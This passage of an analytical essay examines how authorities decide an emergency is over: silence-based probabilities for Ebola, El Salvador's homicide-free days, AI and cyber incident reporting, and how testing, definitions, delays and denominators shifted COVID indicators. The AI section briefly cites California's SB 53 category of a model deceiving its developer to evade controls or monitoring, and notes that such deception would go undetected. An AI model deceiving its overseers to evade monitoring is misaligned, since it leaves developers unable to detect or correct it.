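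P(over given silence) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−*rpt*)).

The table takes even odds at the start (*q* = 0.5) and one event every ten days if the emergency continues (*r* = 0.1).

| Detection rate | Probability that it is over after 42 silent days | Chance that a continuing emergency passes the 42-day test | Days of silence needed for 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 42 |
| 80% | 96.6% | 3.5% | 53 |
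| 50% | 89.1% | 12% | 84 |
| 30% | 77.9% | 28% | 140 |
| 10% | 60.3% | 66% | 420 |

Detection rate and waiting time appear in the formula only as a product, so a team that finds 30 percent of events must wait 42/0.3 = 140 days to get the same evidence that a team finding every event gets in 42. A fixed waiting period doesn't adjust for detection, so it rewards poor detection. An emergency that is still going on is about 19 times as likely to pass the test at 30 percent detection as at 100 percent.

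Usually nobody knows the detection rate. If officials think it is equally likely to be 100 percent or 30 percent, 42 days without a detected incident would make them 87 percent confident that the emergency is over. Their confidence also depends on the odds they started with. Someone who initially saw only a 20 percent chance that the emergency was over would reach 94 percent after 42 days with full detection.

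The rarer the incidents, the longer the wait before their absence shows that the danger has ended. If a continuing danger would cause one incident every two years on average, moving from even odds to 95 percent confidence that it has ended takes almost six years without an incident, even if every incident is detected. This test can therefore end an emergency in reasonable time only if the danger causes frequent incidents while it lasts.

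When reports arrive slowly, the time since the last incident can be shorter than it appears. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* simulates a waning Ebola epidemic in which reports take ten days on average to arrive and no cases have yet been reported for the past week. That week is weak evidence that cases have stopped, since most reports of its cases would still be on their way. Accounting for the delayed reports makes the estimate of whether the epidemic is over more cautious.

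The model's main simplification is the constant rate *r*. In an outbreak, a hidden chain of infection may die out or grow until somebody notices it, so testing the 42-day period requires a model of how cases produce further cases.

### Whether 42 days is too short

Djaafara and colleagues simulated the end of an Ebola outbreak and used the share of simulations with no further cases as their confidence that it was over, aiming for 95 percent. The 42-day rule gave less than 46 percent confidence in most scenarios. It reached 95 percent only when the last patient had been ill unusually long (at least two or three weeks) and most cases were reported, although it did better when transmission was low and every known case was perfectly isolated.

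Djaafara and colleagues traced part of the problem to when the countdown starts. In the West African epidemic, patients recovered about 15 days after their first symptoms or died after about 8. Under the WHO rule, the countdown starts sooner if the last patient dies quickly, so it also ends sooner after the last known infection. Counting from that patient's first symptoms avoids this and makes the wait depend much less on the reporting rate. They therefore proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after those first symptoms, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance and then the official end.

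Based on the average figures, a 63-day count from the onset of symptoms ends about 6 days later than WHO's date when the last patient recovers and about 13 days later when the last patient dies. It can also end earlier. Uganda's last case was reported on June 21, so the 63 days would have run out by August 23, four days before WHO's date. Under this rule, the minister could not have gained time by using a patient's discharge date, though he could still have left the Congolese patient out.

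The 63-day waiting period is a compromise. In simulations where each case infected 0.6 others on average, reaching 95 percent confidence that the outbreak was over took about 72 days from first symptoms if every earlier case was perfectly isolated, and about 107 days if none was. The result depended so heavily on the reproduction number near the end of the outbreak that Djaafara and colleagues doubted any single waiting period could be right. That number is hardest to estimate when few cases are left.

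Contact tracing points the other way. Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, worked out what officials can conclude when they know who infected whom. Suppose that case *i* first had symptoms on day *tᵢ* and has infected *aᵢ* people so far. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a person whom this case infects shows symptoms within *x* days of the case's own. Then

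P(over on day *t*) = ∏ᵢ (1 − *c*(1 − *F*(*t* − *tᵢ*)))^(*k* + *aᵢ*), where *c* = *R*/(*R* + *k*).

*R* is the reproduction number, and a small *k* means that a few people cause most of the infections. Bradbury and colleagues used *R* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.18 for Ebola. Because of the exponent, the more people a patient has already infected, the more likely that patient is to infect others. When *F* has reached 0.9, the chance of causing no further cases is 98 percent for someone who has infected nobody and 63 percent for someone who has infected five people.

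When this method was applied to a 2017 outbreak of eight cases in Likati, in the DRC, the probability that the outbreak was over first passed 99 percent on June 22. Under an older method that doesn't use the tracing data, it did so on June 28. The official declaration came on July 2. Good tracing could therefore have allowed the declaration ten days earlier, with a 1 percent risk that the outbreak wasn't over. Uganda's ministry made roughly this kind of argument nine years later.

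On April 17, three weeks after the first case in the same outbreak and before the second, the formula gave a 96 percent probability that the outbreak was over. Six more cases occurred by May 2. Events with a 4 percent chance do sometimes happen, so this doesn't refute the method, but a health minister who lifted measures at 95 percent would have done so just before nearly all of the outbreak's cases.

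Full records of who infected whom are rarely available during an outbreak. In *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) extended the method by averaging over the possible chains of infection that fit the daily case counts. If officials had accepted a 1 percent risk of further cases, they could have declared the end of the Likati outbreak 12 days earlier than they did, and the end of a 2020 outbreak of 130 cases in Équateur province 23 days earlier. The researchers estimated that the risk on the actual declaration dates was 0.12 percent and 0.01 percent, respectively.

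Different assumptions explain much of why one group found less than 46 percent confidence and another more than 99.8 percent for the same rule. Hart and colleagues assume that a few patients cause most infections, so most chains of infection die out quickly. Djaafara and colleagues also found shorter waits under that assumption. But only Djaafara and colleagues allowed for unreported cases, and their more pessimistic scenarios let every earlier patient go on infecting people as if no hospital had isolated anyone. The two real outbreaks also differed in how long the last patient was ill. The 42-day wait ended 52 days after the last onset of symptoms in Likati and 67 days after it in Équateur, which accounts for most of the difference between 12 days saved and 23.

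The assumption about unreported cases matters most in practice. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier Ebola outbreak in Équateur, which had 54 cases in 2018. A response team arrived on May 8 and left on July 24, under the 42-day rule. The paper estimates the risk of further cases at the start of each week to find when the team could have left with that risk below 5 percent.

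| Share of cases reported | First week in which the risk was below 5% | Days after the last recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 23 | 51 |
| 80% | August 6 | 65 |
| 75% | August 13 | 72 |
| 50% | August 27 | 86 |

The team left at almost exactly the right time when reporting was perfect, but a month early when half the cases were missing. Underreporting matters less here than in the toy model, where halving detection doubles the wait, because a hidden chain of Ebola cases must keep infecting people to survive and may die out on its own.

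Case numbers were low in July while the response team was at work, but Ogi-Gittins and colleagues needed to estimate what would happen after it left. They also handled this problem well, by assuming that each case would again infect 2.79 others, the rate they had estimated for the weeks before the team arrived. In effect, they based the decision on an estimated counterfactual level, the value an indicator would have without the emergency measure.

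*Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a method that accounts for both late and missing reports. All these methods still require someone to estimate how many cases go unseen, and a ministry that wants an early end can argue for an estimate that supports one. A fixed 42-day wait is cruder but leaves less room for argument, although some room remained in Uganda.

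The epidemic in the DRC will be a harder test. By August 27, 2026, four of the 58 affected health zones had gone 42 days without a new case (Cullinan, 2026, *Four DRC Health Zones Mark 42 Days With No New Ebola Infections*). By December 2, the country had 12,550 confirmed cases and active transmission in 44 of 69 zones (WHO, 2026, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*). Health workers were following up only 79 to 84 percent of contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent, and the figure was lowest in Nord Kivu, one of the two worst-hit provinces. In July, residents told reporters that responders could not reach many communities or had abandoned them after attacks. A zone can go 42 days without a recorded case simply because responders have left it.

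### El Salvador's days without homicides

El Salvador's emergency has continued despite many quiet days. The Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception on March 27, 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people in one weekend. The measure suspends constitutional guarantees, and the authorities have made more than 93,000 arrests under it, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). It lapses after about 30 days unless the Assembly renews it. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the Assembly renewed it for the 57th time in November 2026, extending it until December 27.

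The government's favorite indicator is the number of days without a homicide. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) reported 1,212 such days by late September, out of about 1,640 since the measure began. Of these, 224 were in 2026, or 84 percent of the year to that point. If killings occur at random, that share corresponds to about 64 a year, or roughly one per 100,000 in a country of some six million people. The rate in 2015 was 106.3. Even allowing for a large undercount, this is an enormous fall.

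Counting days instead of deaths makes the violence look steadier than it is, because a day with five killings counts the same as a day with one. The count also depends on which deaths officials call homicides. Human rights groups and journalists have long objected that the authorities leave out people whom police and soldiers kill in what they report as clashes, bodies found in hidden graves, and deaths in prison. Salvadoran groups such as Cristosal and Socorro Jurídico Humanitario have documented several hundred deaths in custody since 2022.

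These omissions affect the count in different ways. A body in a hidden grave may be from a gang killing years ago, so adding it to this month's figure would also mislead. Deaths in custody are weak evidence of whether gangs still kill people in the street, but strong evidence of the harm the emergency does. Someone deciding whether to end the emergency needs to know both how many people gangs are killing and how many are dying in custody. A count of homicide-free days leaves out the deaths in custody and some of the gang killings.

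A more complete count would probably not have ended the measure either, because the renewals don't depend on reaching a number. The stated purpose of the decree for the 56th extension was to preserve the results already achieved, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026). Parada's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the ground for the 55th was that the authorities were still detecting conduct linked to gangs. Under this reasoning, no value of the indicator is a reason to stop, because a quiet month is taken as proof that the measure works and a violent month would be taken as proof that the country needs it.

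The government's argument still has some merit, because a low count during the measure doesn't show how many events there would be without it. The more effective the measure, the less a quiet period shows about whether it is still needed. In the silence formula, *r* is the rate of events if the danger persists *while the measure is in force*. Suppose surviving gangs would commit one killing every ten days if the police left them alone, and the measure prevents 95 percent of these. Then *r* falls from 0.1 to 0.005 per day, and 42 silent days raise the probability that the danger has passed from 50 percent to only 55 percent. A full year of silence raises it to 86 percent.

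Ogi-Gittins and colleagues could use Ebola's spread before the response team arrived as a guide to what might happen after it left. El Salvador's 2015 homicide rate is not a comparable guide, because more than 93,000 people have been arrested since then, and many of them would stay in prison if the state of exception ended. The government could learn more by restoring some of the suspended rights, or restoring them in some towns, and watching what happens. The lack of such a test after 57 renewals reflects the Assembly's choices more than the threat from gangs.

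### Counting cyber and AI incidents

A government would need a reliable count of incidents to end an AI or cyber emergency after a quiet period. Laws have begun to require such a count for AI, though they define incidents narrowly.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

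- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
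- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first of these definitions. Several thefts could therefore occur over years without a report. The public will not see individual reports either, since the law provides only for anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

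The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, so on this point the code covers more than the Californian law.

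Both definitions depend on the developer recognizing the incident. Nobody files a report when a model successfully deceives its developer, or when an injury is never connected to a model. In the silence formula, *p* may be lowest for the events that would worry people most. These events should also be rare, so even with good detection it would take years of silence to show much.

Voluntary collections cover more kinds of incidents than mandatory reporting does, but they also have larger gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, relies mainly on press coverage and on people who send in reports. It can include harms that no law requires anyone to disclose. But it leaves out whatever stays inside a company, especially near misses, and it probably underrepresents places and languages that its contributors don't follow. Its count also rises when journalists become more interested in AI.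 Nobody knows the total number of incidents, so nobody can calculate what share the archive contains.

A new reporting duty raises the count even if the danger stays the same. Suppose 100 serious intrusions happen each month and companies voluntarily disclose 10. If a law raises disclosure to 60 percent, the official count rises to 60. A country that had already met an end condition of fewer than 15 a month now appears far from meeting it. Widening the definition of an incident also raises the count, as happened with changes to COVID-19 case definitions. But an official who doesn't want to act on a real rise can also blame it on better reporting. One partial check is to track incidents that people would have noticed even before the law, such as attacks that shut down a hospital. If those stay level while the total rises, better reporting is the more likely explanation.

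Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Japan made the reporting of serious breaches compulsory in 2022, so a new duty can't explain the rise. But reports can increase faster than attacks. One break-in at a company that stores data for many clients can lead each client to file its own report, and publicity about attacks can prompt firms to check their systems and find older breaches. The rise is too steep to dismiss, but the figures alone don't show that attacks increased eightfold.

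Japan also could not have declared an end by waiting for reports to stop, even during the quieter spring. With reports arriving at random at an average of six a day, a day without any would come about once a year. An end condition for breaches has to specify a normal level and require the count to stay below it, as Nigeria's meningitis rule did.

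## How changes in measurement move the number

Breach reports can rise faster than attacks, and case counts can rise or fall while an epidemic stays the same size. An infected person enters the case rate only if they take a test that the health agency counts, the result meets the definition of a case, and an office records it in the right place and in time. Someone then divides the total by a population or a number of beds. A change at any of these steps can move the indicator across a fixed threshold. Many such changes are sensible, and officials often make them openly, which distinguishes them from falsification but also makes it hard to tell whether anyone meant to move the number.

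### Who gets a test

A hypothetical county of 100,000 people may lift its restrictions when it has at most 50 weekly cases per 100,000 and at most 5 percent of tests are positive. In an ordinary week it runs 1,000 tests and 60 of them (6 percent) are positive, so it exceeds both limits. The table shows how the health office can change these figures while the number of infected people stays the same.

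| What the office does | Tests | Cases | Positivity | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests as usual | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Neither |
| Cuts testing by a fifth | 800 | 48 | 6.0% | Cases |
| Adds 500 tests of low-risk people, 2 of them positive | 1,500 | 62 | 4.1% | Positivity |
| Cuts the usual tests by a quarter and adds the 500 | 1,250 | 47 | 3.8% | Both |

If both limits are required, neither change is enough on its own, but the office can combine them. The last row even meets the White House's condition that test volume be flat or rising, because total testing rises by a quarter.

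All of this can happen without any intent to manipulate the number, as when test kits run short or a factory starts to screen its whole workforce. The example assumes that the office cuts its usual tests evenly. If it turned away mainly people without symptoms, cases would fall by less than a fifth and positivity would rise.

Test results put only loose limits on the number of infections. Callaway and Li (2021), in *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic*, assume that a test misses a quarter of infections and that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested ones. Then

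positives / (0.75 × population) ≤ share infected ≤ positives / (0.75 × people tested).

For the county, with one test per person, this means between 80 and 8,000 people are infected. Cutting the tests to 800 lowers the bottom of the range to 64 and leaves the top unchanged. In Tennessee, early in the pandemic, about 3 percent of people had taken a test and about 0.2 percent had tested positive. By the same reasoning, between roughly 0.3 and 8 percent had ever been infected. A limit of exactly 50 cases seems too precise when the ranges are this wide.

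Callaway and Li also argue that if a policy lowers confirmed cases while testing holds steady or rises, it has probably lowered infections too. They found this pattern after Tennessee let anyone take a test, whatever their symptoms. The county's 800-test week would fail this check. The 1,250-test week would pass, and to rule out such cases Callaway and Li add the condition that testing must not shift toward people who are unlikely to be infected. Totals alone can't show whether a county meets that condition. The research service of the German Bundestag likewise concluded that nobody can judge positivity or case rates without knowing the testing strategy behind them.

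Luxembourg tested widely in 2020, and the cases it found led other countries to restrict its travelers. In July Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, listed it as a risk area, and at least ten European countries restricted travelers from Luxembourg. The health minister, Paulette Lenert, said it was "a bit unfair" for countries with less ambitious testing to look only at the case count, according to BusinessLIVE's *Luxembourg ‘laid bare’ by its virus testing regime, but sticks to it* (2020). The foreign minister summoned the German ambassador, Reuters reported, and Luxembourg's officials pointed out that fewer than 1 percent of their tests were positive.

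The German list relied mainly on a limit of 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. In the week of July 20, Luxembourg ran 10,659 tests per 100,000 inhabitants, 5.7 times as many as the next country in Europe, according to Chronicle.lu. At that rate of testing, a country exceeds the limit once 0.47 percent of its tests are positive, compared with 2.7 percent for the next country, which ran about 1,870 tests per 100,000.

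The complaint was partly fair. Delano reported that about a quarter of the cases diagnosed between May and September came from mass screening or from tracing the contacts of people it had found. Removing those cases would bring a rate of 60 below the German limit, but not a rate of 80, and some of those people would have fallen ill and taken a test anyway. Nothing suggests that Luxembourg was gaming the figure, since it kept testing even though this raised its rate and testing less would have been an easy way off the list.

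### Which tests count

A viral test shows whether someone is infected now, and an antibody test shows whether they have ever been infected. Government Executive (2020) reported that in spring 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several states combined the results of the two tests, even though states had based numerical reopening guidelines on these figures.

Antibody tests inflated Georgia's published test total by 57,000, or about 14 percent of all tests, according to KFF Health News' *How States Are Counting Their Tests Is Providing Misleading Picture*. If the county in the example included the same proportion of antibody tests and counted none of the positive ones as cases, its positivity would fall from 6 to 5.2 percent. If it did count them, this week's cases would include infections that might be months old.

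Pennsylvania dated a negative antibody test to the day the laboratory reported it, but a positive one to the day the patient first had symptoms. An expert quoted by Spotlight PA (2020) called this "backdating the numerator and inflating the denominator". The state's positivity was 17.7 percent, down from a high of about 20, so mixing in antibody tests didn't bring it below the 10 percent that experts regarded as the gold standard. It could still distort a trend, and the White House criteria were based on trends. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that in one state, where positive results were already declining, the antibody tests made the decline look steeper.

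The figure that mixed viral and antibody tests was indefensible as a measure of current infection. The evidence on intent points mostly to carelessness. The CDC's Daniel Pollock said the agency had been collecting results through a system built for other diseases. Nearly all were viral tests at first, and antibody tests crept in as they became common. He admitted that the agency could have acted sooner, and told the Associated Press that "hindsight is 20/20", as KSL reported. His account explains how the mixing began, but not why the CDC's website said the figures included only viral tests. The agency removed that wording on May 20, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *'This is a mess'* (2020).

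Some states also called the mixing unintentional. Virginia did it deliberately, which Route Fifty (2020) called "a new low in data standards", but soon reversed the decision. Deliberately choosing a bad method shows that officials knew what they were adding together, but not that they did it to reopen sooner.

### What counts as a severe case

Tokyo used several definitions of a severe case at once. A case was severe by the city's own standard if the patient needed a ventilator or ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The national standard also included patients in intensive-care and similar units. In early 2022, after the Omicron variant arrived, Tokyo added a third definition, which covered patients in certain intensive and emergency care beds and anyone on a ventilator, ECMO or high-flow oxygen.

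The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2022) printed all three results on one sheet on March 1.

| Definition | Severe patients | Beds | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo's original standard | 62 | 510 | 12.2% |
| Tokyo's Omicron definition | 244 | 804 | 30.3% |
| National standard | 656 | 1,468 | 44.7% |

A month earlier, the city had said it would consider asking for a state of emergency when severe patients filled 30 to 40 percent of the beds for them, according to The Japan Times (2022). On the same day, Tokyo was far below that range, just inside it or above it, depending on which patients counted as severe. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *国の新しいレベル分類のための指標* (2022) shows that the trends differed too. Between February 2 and February 9, occupancy almost doubled by Tokyo's original standard, from 5.5 to 10.8 percent, but rose only from 36.8 to 42.1 percent by the national standard.

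Each definition is defensible. Counting ventilators is simple and tracks equipment that a hospital can run out of. But Omicron put many people in intensive care who took up beds and nurses' time without ever needing a ventilator. There is little sign that the city picked its new definition to avoid restrictions, since the change raised the figure from 12 to 30 percent and anyone could compare it with the other two.

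The narrow standard had not led to an early reopening the year before, either. On February 24, 2021, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government counted 69 severe patients for 330 beds, or 21 percent, down from 26 percent a week earlier. Japan still extended the state of emergency from March 7 to March 21 because infections were falling more slowly and doctors said hospitals were still under strain, according to Medical Xpress' *Japan to extend virus state of emergency in Tokyo area* (2021). When it ended, a health ministry official cited a drop in Tokyo's hospital bed occupancy rate from 83.6 percent in January to 25.1 percent, The Nation's *New hospital bed allocation plan required by May* reported.

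### Where officials find the case

Shanghai's end condition in 2022 counted only new cases found outside quarantine. The city began a two-month lockdown at the end of March (Yang, 2023). Officials said they would start to ease it after three days in a row without such a case, which they called "societal zero". On one day that spring, the city reported 7,189 new infections, with and without symptoms, but a societal count of zero. Everyone who tested positive was already in isolation, according to *Shanghai Reports 0 Societal Cases Again, Here's How It Works* in That's.

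An indicator like this can reach zero because officials confine more people. If the county in the example has 60 cases scattered at random and confines 99 percent of its residents, there is a 55 percent chance that all 60 cases are among the confined. The count outside would then be zero even though no one had recovered.

Shanghai completed three days without community cases on May 16, when it reported 823 infections, according to Bloomberg News' *Shanghai Hits Easing Goal of Three Days Without Community Cases* (2022). The South China Morning Post reported that about 860,000 people were then living in sealed compounds, or 3.4 percent of the city's 25 million. If infections had been equally common throughout the city, nearly 800 of the 823 would have been outside those compounds. The city found none there, which was good evidence, if testing was thorough, that the virus was no longer spreading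 freely.

Officials also have a sound reason to exclude quarantined cases, since isolated people can infect few others. But neighbors in a sealed building can still infect one another, and once officials seal a compound because of one case found outside quarantine, every later case there counts as quarantined. The societal count is therefore a better measure of whether the virus is reaching new places than of how much infection is left.

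The city government had a motive to game this indicator, because its executive vice-mayor had publicly set May 20 as the target, and the means, because it decided which compounds to seal. But it kept publishing the total, which the South China Morning Post noted rose to 854 the day after the city met the goal. It also did not reopen as soon as it reached zero. *Shanghai hits prized 'zero COVID' status but lockdown lingers* (Stanway and Pollard, 2022) reports that most residents had to stay confined for longer. *Shanghai Lockdown is Finally Relaxed But Stringent Testing Still Required* (Santos, 2022) reports that the broad easing came on June 1, with at least 890,000 people still confined. Officials who only wanted a number to justify reopening would probably not have waited another two weeks.

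### When the case arrives

Germany's main indicator was the seven-day incidence. The Robert Koch-Institut (RKI) defines it in *7-Tage-Inzidenz der COVID-19-Fälle in Deutschland* (2023) as the number of cases with a report date in the last seven days, divided by the population and multiplied by 100,000. The report date is the day the local health office learns of the case and records it electronically. The office then has until the next working day to pass the case to the state, which has until the working day after that to pass it to the RKI. A case recorded on a Friday can lawfully reach the RKI as late as Tuesday.

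The data for the latest days in the seven-day window are therefore incomplete, and the RKI says this makes its current figures too low. If the example county's 60 cases fall evenly over the week, and on the day of the decision the RKI is still missing all of the last day's cases and half of the previous day's, the reported incidence is 47, which is below the county's limit of 50.

Bavaria had tied further reopening steps to this figure. In a reply published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, the Bavarian government argued that late deliveries were no problem because the RKI files each case under its original report date. This eventually corrects the rate in the archive, but not the figure available on the day of the decision. A case that arrives eight days late is counted in a past week and never enters a current incidence. A district that sent in every case eight days late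 would therefore show an incidence of zero every day of the epidemic.

Something similar happened in Regensburg, a Bavarian city of about 150,000. On July 20, 2022, after a fault in the data link to the state health agency, the city's official incidence was 1.3, based on two late reports, and the surrounding district's was 0. The Regensburger Nachrichten put the city's real figure at more than 1,500, so roughly 2,300 cases were missing. The head of the local health office explained the fault himself, and there was little to gain from a low number because Germany had already dropped most of its restrictions. The case shows how far an honest delay can lower the incidence. In spring 2021, the same delay could have allowed restaurants to open, and nobody could have told from the published figure whether the office had a technical fault, was overworked or was delaying on purpose.

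German officials dated a new hospital admission by the day a health office first learned of the patient's infection, according to CODAG, a group of statisticians at the University of Munich. Someone who went into the hospital ten days after testing positive therefore counted toward a week that had already ended. This reduced the advantage that hospital counts have over case counts.

### What the office leaves blank

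In January 2021 the Italian region of Lombardy spent about a week in the red zone, the strictest tier of restrictions, because its staff had left a data field blank. Italy sorted its regions partly by Rt, the average number of people each case infects. The national health institute, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità, estimated Rt from people with symptoms, using the date their symptoms began. The institute's *Lombardia, l’algoritmo è corretto e funziona in modo uguale* (2021) explains what went wrong.

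Each record had fields for the date of first symptoms and the patient's clinical status. If a record had a date but no status, the institute provisionally treated the patient as having symptoms. If the status was still blank when the patient recovered or died, the institute reclassified the patient as having had no symptoms and removed the case. Lombardy submitted far more of these incomplete records than other regions, then marked many of the patients as recovered. Those cases dropped out of the earlier weeks but stayed in the latest one.

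Suppose that every week brings 1,000 patients with confirmed symptoms and another 300 with a date but no status. The latest week shows 1,300 cases. The week before shows only 1,000, because its 300 patients without a status have since recovered and dropped out of the count. The epidemic appears to have grown by 30 percent in a week, although it hasn't grown.

Lombardy's Rt was initially calculated at 1.4, which put it in the third of Italy's transmission scenarios. SaronnoNews (2021) reported that on January 20 the region sent corrected records, which sharply reduced the number of patients listed with symptoms. According to the official document quoted by Bassani (2021) in *Il documento dell’ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l’errore sulla zona rossa*, the region then fitted the first scenario, used for regions with an Rt below 1, although its overall risk rating stayed high.

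The correction was justified, and the original error was almost certainly unintentional, since it kept Lombardy's own shops shut. Lombardy and the institute disputed who was to blame. According to VareseNews (2021), Lombardy's welfare director said nobody knew how the institute calculated Rt, and the region's new health chief, Letizia Moratti, said she had asked in vain for a 48-hour delay to check the data. The institute replied that it had explained the method to every region, had warned Lombardy several times about the blank fields, and sent out its estimates for checking each week. In an e-mail quoted by Blitz Quotidiano, the region asked for a new Rt because it had changed how it filled in the clinical status, which supports the institute's account.

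For end conditions, when the error was corrected matters more than who was to blame. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the institute had asked Lombardy for a recheck from January 7, and the region replied on January 19, after the minister had put it in the red zone. If the blank fields had lowered Rt instead, shopkeepers would not have been angry and the region would have had no reason to look for the error. People search harder for errors that hurt them, so errors that favor reopening probably survive longer, even when everyone involved is honest.

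### What to divide by

A rate also depends on its denominator. On a normal working day, more than 200,000 workers crossed into Luxembourg from Belgium, France and Germany, making up just under half of its workforce. Luxembourg tested them too, which Lenert said had slightly skewed the results, and later began counting them separately from residents.

Nobody published the size of the effect, but it could matter. Luxembourg had about 626,000 residents. Suppose that 300 residents and 60 cross-border workers test positive in a week. Dividing all 360 cases by the resident population gives a rate of 57.5 per 100,000. Counting only the residents gives 47.9, and counting all 360 cases but adding 200,000 cross-border workers to the population gives 43.6. The first rate is the hardest to defend because it includes the workers in the cases but not in the population. Luxembourg had an interest in making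 the change because it lowered the rate, but the change also corrected a real mismatch, and the minister announced it openly. The change only works if the neighboring countries count the workers whom Luxembourg leaves out.

The denominator in hospital occupancy is partly a matter of choice. When Italy was about to put Lombardy in the red zone, Regione Lombardia (2021) objected in writing to how the ministry calculated intensive-care occupancy, which had a threshold of 30 percent. The region had been reporting about 1,200 beds, the number it could staff and open at very short notice. It now argued that it could reach more than 1,800, as it had in the first wave, and that this figure would keep it from exceeding the threshold. The threshold is 360 patients at 1,200 beds and 540 at 1,800, so the change would allow 180 more patients with no additional nurses.

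This is almost exactly the choice that Chivers imagined for his hospital. Lombardy had opened that many beds before, and the ministry had approved a plan to do so again, so the larger number wasn't false. But hospitals find the extra beds and staff by cutting back other care, and a region that needs them is already in the emergency that the threshold is meant to detect. In this case the motive is documented, because the region asked for a different denominator and, in the same passage, gave the effect on the threshold as its reason.

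## False reporting and how it is detected

Lombardy made its request in writing and gave its reasons, so the ministry could judge it. In false reporting, by contrast, someone submits a figure they know is wrong, or removes one they know is right, and hopes nobody checks. It is hard to know how common this is, because the only known cases are those that were discovered, sometimes by luck.

### Sicily's altered figures

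In November 2020, Italy began sorting its regions into yellow, orange and red zones, using Rt, hospital occupancy and other indicators. From mid-March 2021, a region also went red automatically if it had more than 250 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. For Sicily, with about 4.8 million people, the threshold was about 12,000 cases a week.

On March 30, 2021, police put three people who worked for the epidemiology unit of Sicily's health department under house arrest. TP24's *Sicilian health chief probed over 'altered' COVID data* (2021) reported allegations that they had changed the numbers of new cases and tests the region sent to the Istituto Superiore di Sanità to keep Sicily out of the red zone. Investigators alleged about 40 falsifications, starting in November 2020. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the charges were material and ideological falsification. In Italian law, the first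 means forging or altering a document, and the second means putting false content into a genuine one.

Much of the published evidence comes from wiretaps. In one call, Sicily's health chief, Ruggero Razza, told an official to "spread out a little" some deaths from three days earlier. SiracusaOggi's *Inchiesta sui dati covid in Sicilia, nelle intercettazioni spunta anche Siracusa* describes calls in mid-November 2020 about swabs to "recover" and other data to spread. The swabs were probably positive results that the region had not yet sent to Rome.

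Spreading can keep a region under a threshold without permanently hiding any cases. Suppose a region of Sicily's size has 11,000, 12,600 and 11,000 cases in three successive weeks. The weekly rates are 229, 263 and 229 per 100,000, so the second week triggers the red zone. If an official holds back 700 of the second week's cases until the third, the rates become 229, 248 and 244, and the region never enters the red zone even though the three-week total is correct.

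Delaying reports of positive tests works only for a short peak. If the true weekly rate starts at 260 cases per 100,000 people and grows by 20 percent a week, an official who never reports more than 250 has a backlog of 10 cases per 100,000 after the first week and 396 after the fourth. In Sicily, that would be about 19,000 people with unreported positive tests, and many of them would be asking why nobody had called them.

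The automatic rule was only about two weeks old when the police made the arrests, so most of the alleged changes came before it. In those earlier months a lower case count might have helped the region, but nobody could have calculated by how much. The 250 rule did not count deaths. The call about deaths is therefore good evidence that Razza was willing to have figures moved to other days, but weaker evidence of a plan to avoid the red zone.

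Razza resigned and denied wrongdoing. The governor, Nello Musumeci, stood by him and asked what Sicily could have gained, since it had asked Rome to make it a red zone for two weeks when its data would have let it stay orange. The argument has some force, because a government that only wanted to keep shops open would not have volunteered to close them. But the alleged falsifications went on for more than four months, much longer than the two weeks Sicily requested. A region might also want to choose the date of its lockdown rather than leave the choice to Rome.

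These accounts date from the investigation, before any trial, so they record what prosecutors suspected and what the defense replied. Razza returned to his post in June 2021 and has sat in the European Parliament since 2024. On November 6, 2026, a judge in Palermo closed a separate investigation of Razza and eleven other people. Lo Verso (2026) explained in *Raccomandazioni e incarichi nella sanità* that it concerned appointments and contracts in the health service, so its closure did not settle the case about the COVID figures.

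According to TP24, investigators had found falsified data from a single laboratory and followed the evidence from there. Monitoring of the regional numbers played no part in the discovery.

### Washington's missing spike

Washington, DC, entered its second phase of reopening on June 22, 2020. The criteria for this phase included a 14-day decline in cases. Allison Hrabar, a paralegal who checked the city's figures every morning, accused the mayor, Muriel Bowser, of manipulating them, and wrote about it in The Drift.

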